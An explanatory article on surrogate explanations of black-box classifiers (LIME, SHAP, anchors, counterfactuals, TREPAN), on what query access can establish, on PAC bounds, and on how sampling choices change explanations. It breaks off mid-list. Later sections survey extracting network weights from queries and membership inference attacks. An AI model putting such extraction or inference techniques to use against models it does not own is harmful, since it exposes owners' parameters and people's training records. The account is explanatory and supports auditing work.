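# What surrogate explanations of a black-box classifier can and cannot show

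## What a surrogate explanation is

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applications into "approve" and "refuse". Many modern classifiers contain millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why one applicant got a loan and another did not. Owners also often keep the numbers private. A surrogate explanation avoids both problems by using only the classifier's inputs and outputs. An analyst feeds the classifier many inputs, records its outputs, and fits a much simpler model to the records, such as a short formula or a small decision tree. The analyst then presents the simpler model as an account of the classifier. The classifier is called the target model, written f, and the simpler model is called the surrogate, written g.

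Suppose a lender's target model approves applicants whose income exceeds their debt by more than 20,000, except that it rejects everyone from one district. That district holds 2% of applicants, and half of them meet the income test. An analyst who doesn't know about the exception collects a set of decisions and arrives at the surrogate "approve if income minus debt is over 20,000". The surrogate agrees with the target model on the 98% of applicants who live outside the district and on the 1% who live inside it and fail the income test, for a total of 99%. Inside the district they agree on 50% of applicants, and the other 50% are people the lender rejected because of their address. The rate of agreement is the surrogate's fidelity, and it depends on which applicants are counted.

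### What the analyst can see

An analyst with query access can only submit inputs to the target model and see its outputs. Inside access also covers the model's weights, internal activity, training data and code. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares auditing a model to testing a car. An auditor who can only query the model is like someone who may crash-test the car, while an auditor who has the weights is like someone who may also inspect every component.

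Query access varies in how much information the target model returns. At the lowest level, it returns only a label, the predicted class. *Label Forensics* (2025) deals with a text classifier of this kind, which gives no indication of confidence. Other systems return a score, the number from which the label is derived, such as a 0.48 probability of repayment where the cut-off is 0.5. An applicant with that score was nearly approved, which the label "refuse" doesn't show. Where there are more than two classes, the system may return the full set of probabilities, so the analyst can also see which class came second. Some systems return the logit, the raw number that the classifier converts into a probability between 0 and 1.

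The benefit of seeing a model's scores or logits instead of only its labels depends on the task. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, tested whether a model's rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by more than five percentage points. They queried the model on one person at a time and stopped when they had enough evidence. For one model trained on Californian census data, the test took an average of 2,349 queries with labels, 2,157 with scores and 708 with logits. With scores and logits, the test compares group averages of those numbers as a stand-in for the gap in decisions. When they compared only people whose true outcome was positive, the test on the same model usually reached a verdict with labels but usually did not with logits.

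Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found a similar split between tasks. When an auditor was estimating the gap between two groups' average predictions, extra queries generally helped more than extra access. When the auditor was trying to catch an owner who answers a query with the model's response to a different input, labels alone did no better than guessing, however many queries the auditor made. The raw score helped a little, and inside access to the network's hidden layers helped further.

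The usual names for these grades are unreliable, so it is safer to name the output the analyst gets. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) classes sampling probabilities as "grey-box" access, while Pitsiorlas and colleagues note that some people call logits "white-box" even though seeing them doesn't require seeing the model's parameters.

### From decision trees to LIME and SHAP

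The lender's surrogate is global, meaning that it approximates the target model over all applicants. In 1996, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented an early method for building global surrogates. The method, TREPAN, turns a neural network into a decision tree, a flow chart of questions with a class at the end of each branch. Ordinary tree-growing algorithms run short of data near the bottom of the tree because few training examples get that far. TREPAN avoids this by generating as many new examples as the tree needs and using the network to label them. Each question can also combine several conditions, for example by asking whether at least two of three hold.

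Trees limited to 15 questions each agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test examples across four data sets, which ranged from congressional votes to DNA. Craven and Shavlik pointed out that the method does not depend on the network's architecture and would work on other opaque classifiers too. It needs the training data as well as queries, because it uses that data to give the invented examples plausible values.

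A tree of 15 questions has to leave out some of the target model's behaviour, and an applicant the lender has refused wants to know about one decision. A local surrogate describes the target model only near one input. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) describe the trade-off in *Understanding surrogate explanations*. Over a smaller region, a surrogate of the same complexity can match the target model more closely, but it then covers fewer cases, and a perfect match on a tiny region is of little use.

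*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) moved toward local explanation by computing, for each input separately, which features would move the prediction most. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), made local surrogates popular. It fits a small linear formula around a single input and treats the classifier as a black box. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin conceded that an explanation can seldom be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has since used this limitation to argue for models simple enough to read.

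A year later, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that LIME and five other methods all produce the same kind of surrogate, consisting of a constant plus one number for each feature that is present. They set three conditions for these numbers. Together with the constant, they must add up to the target model's output. A missing feature must get zero. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination with the others, its number must not fall. Once the analyst has decided what it means for a feature to be missing, only one set of numbers meets all three conditions. These numbers come from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members, and Lundberg and Lee named their version SHAP.

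### The procedure

Most local surrogates are built with the same procedure, which Poyiadzi and colleagues present as a short algorithm. Its steps are listed below, with the choice of input counted as a separate step.

1. Choose an input. Take an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 20, who lives outside the refused district and got the loan.
2. Generate variants. The analyst makes copies with some features altered: income 48, debt 35, and so on. For text, LIME deletes words at random; for images, it greys out patches. The distribution that supplies the variants is the fitting distribution.
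3. Query the target model on every variant and record the label or score.
4. Fit a simple model to the records, usually giving more weight to variants that resemble the original. In LIME the weight falls off exponentially with the square of the distance, and the analyst sets a limit on how many features the formula may use.
5. Report the terms of the simple model: income counts for approval, debt against.

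To build a global surrogate, the analyst samples inputs from the whole population instead of choosing a single input. Both local and global surrogates require a substantial number of queries. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 variants per explanation in their experiments with simulated users. On a laptop, 5,000 variants took under three seconds for a forest of 1,000 decision trees, while one explanation of a large image network took about ten minutes.

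According to Poyiadzi and colleagues, the methods in this family differ mainly in how they sample the variants and how they weight them. The analyst, not the target model, determines both.

### Five kinds of explanation

A LIME weight is the coefficient of one feature in the linear surrogate fitted around one input. In a text classifier, a word's weight estimates, from nearby variants of the input, how much the score for a class rises when the word is present instead of deleted.

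A SHAP value is a feature's share of the difference between the target model's output for a given input and its average output. It is the average change in the model's expected output when that feature is revealed, taken over every order in which the input's features could be revealed one at a time. Features that are still hidden take stand-in values from a set of reference inputs called the baseline.

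We can compare the applicant, who has income 60 and debt 20, with a single reference applicant from outside the district, who has income 45 and debt 30. The model refuses the reference applicant because the difference between income and debt is only 15. We count approval as 1 and refusal as 0. If we first replace the reference applicant's income with the applicant's, the difference becomes 30 and the model approves, so income gets the whole point and debt gets nothing. If we replace the debt first, the difference becomes 25 and the model also approves, so debt gets the point. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets one half. If we instead use a reference applicant with income 30 and debt 20, income gets 1 and debt gets 0, although neither the applicant nor the lender's model has changed. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods,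 that every feature attribution (any explanation that gives each feature a number for its share in one prediction) relies on assumptions of this sort.

SHAP values are also coefficients of a surrogate model. Lundberg and Lee proved that the five-step procedure produces them if the analyst switches features on and off and uses a particular set of weights, which are largest for variants with nearly all features on or nearly all off.

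A gradient lists how fast the score changes as each feature, such as income or debt, increases slightly. Someone with inside access to a neural network can calculate it directly. Someone who sees only scores can estimate it by changing the input slightly, querying again and dividing the change in score by the size of the change in input. *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data* (2019) does this along many random directions and averages the results. This method fails when only labels are available, because a tiny change in input almost never changes the label. Baehrens and colleagues therefore fitted a smooth surrogate to the labels and used its slope. Even an exact gradient can mislead. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (Cai and Wunder, 2023) gives the example of an S-shaped score that depends on only one feature. Far out on the flat part of the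 curve, the slope is nearly zero, so that feature appears not to matter.

An anchor is an if-then rule that nearly determines the prediction. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) required that the target model give the same label to at least 95% of the variants that satisfy the rule. For a model trained on data from a lending website, one anchor was "if the credit score is 649 or less, predict bad loan". An anchor specifies where it applies, which a LIME weight does not, but it can still be wrong for up to 5% of the variants that satisfy it. In the lender's case, if 2% of the variants came from the refused district, "income at least 60 and debt at most 20" would pass as an anchor for approval because it would hold for the other 98%, even though it would be wrong for every applicant in the district.

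A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, ideally the smallest such change. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a lender that refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them with £45,000. For an applicant in the refused district, a higher income would not be enough, because every counterfactual that leads to approval includes a change of address.

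### Outputs, workings and truth

People who ask for an explanation of a classifier may want to know what it outputs, how it computes those outputs, or whether those outputs are correct about the world. The same sentence can seem to answer any of these questions. "The model rejected her loan application because of her debt" may mean that a lower debt would have led to approval, that some part of the program evaluated her debt and classed it as too high, or that people with that much debt do not repay.

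Queries give direct evidence of what a model outputs, but not of how it computes those outputs. The lender's program might contain a line of code that explicitly refuses applicants from the district, or it might be a network that picked up the pattern from years of refusals by loan officers. If the two programs return the same outputs for every applicant, the same surrogate fits both equally well, though a court or a regulator might care a great deal which one the lender runs. Wachter and colleagues make this distinction for their own method, saying that counterfactuals describe how a decision depends on outside facts and are not meant to convey the algorithm's internal logic.

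A surrogate explanation can describe what moved a classifier's output without showing whether the classifier is right about the world. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94% accuracy on messages it had not seen in training. LIME put weight on the word "Posting", which comes from the message headers. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation was useful as a description of what moved the output, but the pattern it described was an accident of the data. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%.

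Craven and Shavlik measured accuracy, which is agreement with the true class, separately from fidelity, which is agreement with the network. On one of their DNA data sets, the tree meant to explain the network agreed with the true class on 87.6% of test examples and with the network on only 85.7%.

Feature attributions invite the same confusion about causes. A large positive attribution for income concerns the figure in the income field of the application, not whether a pay rise would make the applicant more likely to repay. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions answer causal questions only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that analysts rarely state these assumptions. Counterfactuals can be misread in the same way. Wachter and colleagues imagine someone who trusts Capricorns more than other people. If a lender's model worked that way, "had you been born in early January,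 you would have got the loan" could be a correct explanation of the model's decision.

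## What queries can and cannot establish about a classifier

### Programs with the same outputs

An analyst with query access cannot tell apart two programs that return the same output for every input, however many queries they make. The analyst's first query is the same whichever program is running, because there are no answers yet to react to. Both programs give the same answer, so the second query is also the same, and so on. After any number of queries, the analyst has the same record in both cases. If "a programmer wrote this rule" is true of one program and false of the other, the analyst cannot tell from the record which one is running.

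The hand-written and learned versions of the lender's refusal rule are such a pair. If the lender retrains the model on newer applications, the learned pattern may fade, while the hand-written code stays until someone deletes it. Queries cannot show intent either. A manager might have ordered the refusals out of prejudice or after a run of fraud, or nobody at the company might know about them.

Outputs do give hints about mechanism. A refusal rule that follows the district boundary exactly looks more like a line of code than a pattern learned from data. That inference is reasonable, but it depends on what the analyst already believes about the programs people write and the patterns networks learn. It can shift the odds between hand-written and learned rules in general, but it cannot distinguish a particular hand-written rule from a learned one with the same outputs.

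He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, worked out an exact example with two small, noisy networks. The first has four units that feed back into one another, while the second only passes signals forward along a chain. If an experimenter sets the input and reads the output two steps later, both networks respond with the same probabilities. Yet the first has 0.28 bits of integrated information, a measure of how far a system works as a whole instead of as separate parts, and the second has zero.

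The same paper proves that establishing any claim about mechanism takes at least log(1/α)/D trials on average, where α is the tolerated chance of asserting the claim wrongly, and D is the information that one trial gives against the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false. D is zero for trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay, so no number of them is enough. If each trial also reads one interior unit, the paper calculates that about 17 trials give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network. Reading all four units reduces this to about four trials.

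Ordinary networks have the same ambiguity. One network might triple its input and then double the result, while another doubles first and then triples. Both multiply by six, but their intermediate values differ. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) studies networks built from such multiplications and shows that their weights can drift far, changing the internal values, while the output stays fixed. The versions differ in their sensitivity to noise, so two models that give identical outputs now may give different ones once someone disturbs them.

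Trained language models vary in a similar way, although their outputs are close rather than identical. He and colleagues compared training runs of one language model that differed only in their random seed. A single attention head (a component that carries information between words) was enough to carry the answer to a task in one run, but another run needed five. The accuracies were 99% and 97%.

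Access to a classifier's internals can break these ties, but it does not guarantee a single explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) builds on a finding by Méloux and colleagues that one circuit inside a network can fit several interpretations and one interpretation can fit several circuits.

### How many queries a hidden rule takes

Queries give much better evidence about a classifier's outputs than about its internal workings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that an audit needs at least query access, partly because the answers show how the system behaves, whatever goes on inside it. This assumes that the auditor and the customers are dealing with the same system. If the lender's model approves an applicant and then refuses the same application with only the district changed, the district affects at least one decision,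 and no later query can overturn that. Showing that the district never matters is much harder, because any applicant the analyst has not tried could be an exception.

Random queries find the lender's rule slowly. The rule affects only the 1% of applicants who live in the district and pass the income test, so 300 random queries all miss it with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the general formula. If a behaviour appears on a fraction ε of the sampled inputs, the analyst needs 1/ε queries on average to see it once, and about ln(1/η)/ε to keep the chance of missing it below η.

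An analyst can also see the behaviour without being able to identify the rule behind it. In 300 queries, the analyst can expect to find about three applicants who pass the income test but are still refused. If the form has 30 other yes/no questions that split applicants evenly, those three applicants will, on average, all give the same answer to seven or eight of them by chance, so the district is only one of several possible explanations for the refusals.

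A paired query is far quicker. The analyst resubmits one approved application with only the district changed. If the lender serves 50 districts, 49 such queries cover the others. This works because the analyst thought to test districts. An analyst without a suspicion can still change each field in turn, which takes few queries as long as the exception depends on one field alone.

Exceptions that depend on a combination of inputs are harder to find with queries. Thirty yes/no inputs have 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, which an analyst could work through, but they have 2^30 (1,073,741,824) complete combinations. If the model departs from its usual behaviour at only one of these, every other query returns the usual answer and gives no hint of where to look. At 1,000 queries a second, trying every combination takes about 12 days for 30 inputs and about 36 million years for 60.

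Choosing queries cleverly does not always help. Srivastava considers exceptions scattered at random over a fraction ε of the inputs. Each new query then hits an exception with probability ε, however the analyst picks it, so the chance that m queries find any exception is at most mε.

A related problem arises when test inputs differ from the inputs the system receives in use. In one of Srivastava's examples, testers rarely drive a self-driving car in snow, but a customer then drives it in a snowy region. The paper proves that, after m random tests, no method of estimating the failure rate in use can guarantee an average error below (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m, where ε is the share of affected cases in testing, δ is their share in use, and L is the extra loss in those cases. If snow falls on one test drive in 1,000 (ε = 0.001) but on half of the customer's drives (δ = 0.5), and the car may or may not fail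 whenever it snows (L = 1), this limit is about 11 percentage points after 100 tests.

Srivastava also proves, on a cryptographic assumption, that some planted behaviours escape any feasible number of queries.

All of these counts assume that the analyst knows little about the target model beforehand. They change if the analyst knows its model class, the set of functions it could be. For example, a Lipschitz bound limits how fast the output can change with a feature, so an analyst who knows the bound can rule out large changes in the output between two nearby queries.

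### What a surrogate that fits every answer guarantees

The figure of 300 queries applies to one suspicion, or one surrogate, that the analyst fixed in advance. An analyst usually picks the surrogate after seeing the answers, and that takes more evidence, because among many candidates a poor one may match the answers by luck. Learning theory gives a bound for this situation. Let H be the set of candidate surrogates, |H| the number of them, e the disagreement the analyst will tolerate and d the tolerated chance that the guarantee fails. The analyst draws m inputs at random, queries the target model on them and accepts a surrogate that matches every answer. A sufficient number of queries is

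m ≥ (1/e)(ln|H| + ln(1/d)).

The bound follows from the same arithmetic as the hidden rule. A candidate is bad if it disagrees with the target model on more than a fraction e of inputs. A bad candidate matches one random answer with probability below 1 − e, so it matches all m answers with probability below (1 − e)^m, which is at most exp(−em). There are at most |H| bad candidates, so the chance that any of them matches all m answers is at most |H| × exp(−em). Setting this to at most d and solving for m gives the bound.

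With e = 0.01, d = 0.05 and a million candidates, the bound is 1,682 queries. With a single candidate it is 300, so choosing among a million requires 1,382 more queries. The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a billion candidates require only 2,372 queries. Increasing precision has a larger effect, since halving e doubles the number of queries.

An analyst who meets the bound can be 95% confident that the accepted surrogate agrees with the target model on at least 99% of inputs drawn from the same distribution as the sample. Learning theorists call such a result "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The guarantee does not apply to other distributions, such as applicants from the refused district alone.

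The guarantee also does not establish where the surrogate and the classifier still disagree. Suppose the lender had a second secret rule that changed the decision for one applicant in 1,000. A surrogate that left out this rule but was otherwise perfect would match all 1,682 answers with probability 0.999^1682, or about 19%. The analyst would then accept an explanation that omits the rule, and the guarantee would still be true, since 99.9% agreement is better than 99%.

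The bound also does not apply when no candidate matches every answer. If H contains only rules about income and debt, the best of them will fail to match about 17 of 1,682 answers because of the refused district. The analyst must then add candidates that mention the district or accept a surrogate that makes some mistakes.

### Decision trees for BERT's pronouns

Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, took the second course. Their theorem allows a surrogate to get up to k of the sampled answers wrong, in exchange for a larger sample:

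m ≥ (1/e)[ln(|H|(k + 1)e^(1−k)/d) + k] + k.

They applied it to four language models that fill in a missing word in a sentence, two versions of BERT and two of its relative RoBERTa. Each sentence said that somebody was born in a certain period and place and has a certain occupation, and the model supplied the first word. Since the most likely words were "he" and "she", this turned each model into a two-class classifier. Five birth periods, nine places and eight occupations gave 360 possible sentences.

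The study set e at 0.2 and d at 0.1 to aim for at least 80% fidelity with 90% confidence. For trees of ten questions, this required 257 queries if the tree had to match every answer, 409 if it could miss ten and 481 if it could miss 15. With no misses allowed, the formula gives eight fewer queries than the textbook bound because one step of the proof replaces every power of e with e itself, which is invalid for the zeroth power. This error is small, and the study has a better check on its trees than the theorem.

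That check compared the trees with the language models on all 360 sentences. On average, ten-question trees grown from 409 queries disagreed with BERT-large on 0.9% of sentences and with RoBERTa-base, the worst case, on 5.6%. Fidelity was therefore between 94.4% and 99.1%, far above the promised 80%.

The trees showed that the pronoun these models choose depends mainly on occupation and less on birth period and place. The most frequent rule across the trees was that a nurse is "she", which made up half of the common rules counted. "He" for an industrialist made up 18%, for a footballer 16% and for a boxer 12%. "She" for a fashion designer and for a dancer made up 2% each. An earlier study by Blum and colleagues found similar biases in the same models using a different method of extracting rules.

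The guarantee adds little to this result. Each occupation appears in 45 of the 360 sentences, or 12.5%, so a tree could be wrong about every sentence on nurses and still meet the 20% tolerance. The full count supports the claim about nurses, because even the worst ten-question trees were wrong about 20 sentences on average, fewer than half of those about any one occupation. The 409 queries are also more than the 360 needed to ask about every sentence once. The theorem becomes useful when there are too many possible inputs to list, but then nobody can do the full count, and a claim about one occupation needs either a much smaller e or separate queries about that occupation.

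The trees describe only which pronoun a model supplies in one template, for eight occupations. They do not show where in the network the bias arises, or how the models would refer to a nurse in a longer text.

### Recovering a network's weights from its outputs

An analyst who knows what kind of program the target model is can learn much more, and can sometimes recover nearly all of the model's weights. The best-studied case is the ReLU network, in which each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise.

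In a ReLU network, a unit that computes 2x − 6 is off below x = 3 and on above it, so the slope of the network's output changes at 3. The position of this kink gives the ratio between the unit's weight and its constant. With many inputs, the kinks of a first-layer unit lie along a flat surface, and the tilt of the surface gives the unit's weights up to a common factor. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that, for all but a negligible set of networks, the surfaces of deeper units bend exactly where they cross those of units in earlier layers. The amount of bending depends on the weight that connects the two units. If the surfaces of every pair of connected units cross somewhere, the whole pattern of surfaces determines the number of layers, their sizes and the weights of every hidden layer.

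Queries can determine a ReLU network's parameters only up to changes that leave its outputs the same. Reordering the units in a layer doesn't affect the outputs, and neither does doubling a unit's incoming weights and constant while halving its outgoing weights. Some ReLU networks allow other such changes.

Weight recovery does not contradict the fact that queries cannot distinguish between programs with the same outputs, because the analyst already knows that the target model is a ReLU network. If the target were a lookup table with the same outputs, the procedure would return the same weights, but they would not describe anything inside it.

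In their experiments, Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. Cryptographers then took up the problem, because a network with secret weights resembles a cipher with a secret key. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) give the history in *Navigating the Deep*. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues used about three million queries to recover a 100,000-parameter network trained to read handwritten digits, in less than an hour. Their method could not recover more than about three layers. Liu and colleagues recovered almost all the weights of a network with eight hidden layers, though each layer had only eight units. Their copy was accurate to within 0.04% on 73% of the input space.

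These results depend on generous conditions. The analyst knows the architecture, can submit any list of numbers as input and sees the raw output. The target model also computes that output with 64-bit precision. A lender's web form that accepts only plausible incomes and returns "approve" or "refuse" meets almost none of these conditions.

Researchers have since relaxed some of the conditions. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), Ito, Miura and Todo recovered trained networks from labels alone. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 units and classified small images of digits or clothing. Recovering each four-layer network took about 5 billion queries, and each six-layer network about 105 billion. At 1,000 queries a second, the queries for a six-layer network, which has about 14,000 parameters, would take more than three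 years.

The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random-noise test inputs. The copies left out units that were active on at most 1% of noise inputs. Such units might be active more often on the pictures of digits or clothes that the networks were built to sort, so agreement on noise does not measure agreement on those pictures.

Units that hardly ever switch on or off are a more general obstacle, as the same three researchers had shown in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025). A kink appears only where a unit switches. In deep networks, some units stay on for practically every input, and the number of queries needed to see one switch grows exponentially with depth. If the analyst ignores such a unit, the errors spread to later layers. The paper's remedy recovers the combined effect of the unit and the next layer without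 ever seeing the unit switch. The copy then has the right outputs as long as the unit stays on, but it may be wrong on the rare inputs that turn the unit off. The hidden rule poses the same problem, though here the analyst knows almost everything else about the model.

Knowing the architecture has turned out to matter less for convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) worked out the filter sizes and other design choices from the same queries that reveal the weights. They recovered the exact architecture of every network they tested, whether the queries returned raw outputs or only labels.

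Network size and numerical precision still limit the recovery of weights from queries. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), which studies a different way to steal weights, excluded query-based attacks because they need high precision, typically 64 bits, and small or simple networks. Its own targets were larger convolutional networks that use 16-bit arithmetic. *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) covers one block of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, but a large language model has dozens of blocks. An analyst therefore cannot count on recovering a large commercial classifier's weights from queries, although the limits have moved quickly since 2020.

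### What outputs reveal about training data

A model's outputs also carry some evidence about its training data. A former applicant might want to know whether the lender trained its model on their file. The usual method is a membership inference attack, which tries to decide whether a given record was in the training data. *Res-MIA* (2026) traces it to Shokri and colleagues, who trained several imitations of the target model, called shadow models. Because they knew which records each shadow model was trained on, they could learn how a model's outputs differ between those records and others. The method works because models partly memorise their training data, and *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) notes that the records they leak are often outliers. The analyst does not always need scores, since a method called OSLO identifies members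 with high precision from labels alone, according to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026). The survey also describes language models and image generators that reproduced training examples outright after repeated prompting.

These tests can easily mislead. If the known training records date from 2020 and the comparison records from 2024, a test may detect the difference in years instead of membership. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) describes this problem and says that researchers now often prefer to pool evidence over many records to test whether a whole data set was used. It adds that training shadow models has become too expensive for the largest models. Even a well-designed test can only find records that affected the model. If the lender's model would have been the same without a particular file, its outputs would be the same too, and no query can show whether the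 file was in the training data.

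## Choosing the inputs on which the surrogate is fitted

A surrogate explanation depends on how far the analyst changes each feature and which values occur together in the variants. Two careful analysts can therefore report different weights for the same decision by the same model.

### The width of the neighbourhood

The simplest case has one feature, x, and a target model that outputs 1 when x is above zero and 0 otherwise. Suppose we want to explain the output at x = −1. We draw variants from a normal distribution centred on −1 with standard deviation s, query the model on each, and fit a straight line whose slope is the explanation.

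The least-squares slope is the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input, which is s². Variants below zero have output 0 and add nothing to the covariance. Variants above zero add their distance from −1. Averaged over all variants, this comes to s × φ(1/s), where φ is the standard normal density, the height of the bell curve. Dividing by s² gives

slope = φ(1/s)/s.

| Standard deviation s | Variants above zero | Fitted slope |
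|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.24 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.097 |

For an applicant whose income is 10,000 below the threshold, these widths correspond to typical income changes of 2,500, 10,000 and 40,000. The narrowest neighbourhood makes income look irrelevant. The slope peaks when the width s equals the distance to the threshold, then falls as s increases because the line is fitted to long flat stretches on either side of the jump.

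All three slopes are correct fits to the same model, but each describes a different region. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved more generally that, with normally distributed perturbations and no further weighting, the fitted slope for each feature equals the model's gradient averaged over the neighbourhood. Our step model has a zero gradient everywhere except at the jump, so the fitted slope depends only on how densely the variants cover that point. The analyst therefore has to specify the size of the change in income before asking how much income matters here.

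### When LIME's weights follow the gradient

The standard version of LIME for tables divides each feature into ranges, called bins. By default it uses four, each holding a quarter of the reference data. To make a variant, LIME picks a bin at random for every feature and then a value inside that bin. For each feature, the surrogate receives only a 1 if the variant falls in the same bin as the explained input, or a 0 if it doesn't. A weight for income therefore compares incomes in the applicant's own bin with incomes in the other bins.

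*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives what a slightly simplified LIME returns when the target model is linear, so the explanation can be checked against the model's coefficients. The result is partly reassuring because each LIME weight is the model's gradient for that feature multiplied by a factor, so a feature that the model ignores gets a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise.

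The factor, however, depends on the neighbourhood's width and on where the input lies within its bin, so it differs between features. Garreau and von Luxburg tested LIME on a model with ten features that computes 10x₁ − 10x₂ and ignores the other eight. Although x₁ and x₂ have equal influence, their LIME weights were about 11.4 and −4.1 at a width of 1. At a width of 0.53, the weight of x₂ fell to zero while that of x₁ did not.

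To see why this happens, consider where the variants are centred once LIME has weighted them by closeness. The centre lies between the average of the data and the explained input, and it moves towards the input as the width shrinks. If the centre falls exactly in the middle of the input's bin, the variants outside the bin have the same average value as those inside it. A linear model then gives both groups the same average output, and the comparison comes to zero. For a feature with mean μ and standard deviation σ, an input at ξ and a bin from a to b, this happens when

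width² = σ²(2ξ − a − b)/(a + b − 2μ),

provided that the right-hand side is positive. With μ = 0, σ = 1, a bin from 0 to 0.674 and an input at 0.45, the weight vanishes at a width of 0.58. At smaller widths the weight has the wrong sign, because most of the variants outside the bin now lie above it.

The default software measures closeness differently, by counting the features on which a variant falls outside the input's bin. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) showed that under this rule, the weights for a linear model depend on the number of bins but not on the width. Each LIME weight is the model's coefficient times the gap between the average value in the input's bin and the average across the other bins. Suppose a feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the input is at 1. With four bins, the averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and the gap is 2.5 −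 (−0.83) = 3.33. With five bins, the input falls in the middle one, whose average is 0, and the other four also average 0, so the weight is zero whatever the coefficient. In the paper's experiment, changing from four bins to five brought all ten weights of a linear model close to zero.

Width matters again when the target model is curved. For a model trained on wine data, one weight changed sign as the width increased, so a user could read the same feature as raising or lowering the prediction, depending on the width. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths, where the weights are stable, and consider the default width satisfactory.

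The drawback of that stability is that the default neighbourhood is hardly local. The paper gives the default width as √(0.75d) for d features, at which a variant outside the input's bin on every feature still gets 51% of the maximum weight. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives the default as 0.75√d, which lowers the figure to 41%. Because of the binning, two inputs in the same bins also get the same explanation, apart from noise, while two nearly identical inputs on either side of a bin edge may get very different ones.

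An explanation of one prediction can reflect how the model behaves on very different inputs, even when it is computed exactly. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) considers a model that uses features 1 and 2 when feature 6 is negative, and features 3 and 4 when it is positive. For an input with a negative feature 6, features 3 and 4 don't affect the prediction or any prediction nearby, yet SHAP gives them credit. In half of the orders in which SHAP reveals features, feature 3 comes before feature 6. Feature 6 then takes stand-in values, and feature 3 affects the output whenever one of these is positive. If feature 6 is positive half of the time, feature 3 gets a quarter of the credit it would get in a model that always used it. Amoukou and Brunel report that LIME also has trouble identifying the locally important features of such a model.

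### Variants that could not exist

Changing features at random can produce records that no person could have. The target model still returns an output for these records, but its training data contained nothing like them, so the output reflects how the model happens to extrapolate. A surrogate fitted to these outputs describes that extrapolation as well as the model's behavior on realistic records.

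In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) measured how often generated inputs are physically impossible, using the Adult data set, a widely used collection of US census records. The experiment used five numerical features: age, years of education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. For each of 250 people, Burger generated 5,000 variants by each of three methods and checked that age, gains and losses were not negative and that weekly hours were between 0 and 168.

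Adding independent normal noise to each feature broke at least one limit in 72.86% of the variants, and noise with the same correlations as the real data did so in 73.20%. Most people in the data have neither capital gains nor capital losses. Symmetrical noise turns a zero negative half of the time, so independent noise turns at least one of the two zeros negative 75% of the time. Sampling whole records from the 150 most similar people in the training data broke no limits.

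Preserving correlations between features helps avoid combinations that are possible but rare. In a data set on breast tumours, the average radius and the average perimeter are almost perfectly correlated. When Burger varied them independently, a detector flagged 66.4% of the variants as unusual, compared with 11.7% when the noise kept the correlation. For radius and texture, which are weakly correlated, the rates were 7.5% and 7.3%.

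Neither kind of oddity proves that an explanation is wrong. An analyst who wants to know whether the lender's program accepts a negative debt should query it with negative debts. But a surrogate fitted mostly on impossible applicants should not be presented as an account of how the program treats real ones.

### Six ways to sample the same neighbourhood

Burger then tested how much the choice of variants changes an explanation. The target model was a random forest, a collection of 100 decision trees, trained on six Adult features: age, working hours, type of employer, marital status, occupation and family relationship. For each of 250 people, Burger fitted six linear surrogates with LIME's fitting procedure, using 1,500 variants each time. The surrogates differed only in where the variants came from:

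- **Joint reference:** whole records, drawn with replacement from the 150 most similar people in the training data.
- **Joint redraw:** a fresh draw from the same 150 people, to measure ordinary variation between runs.
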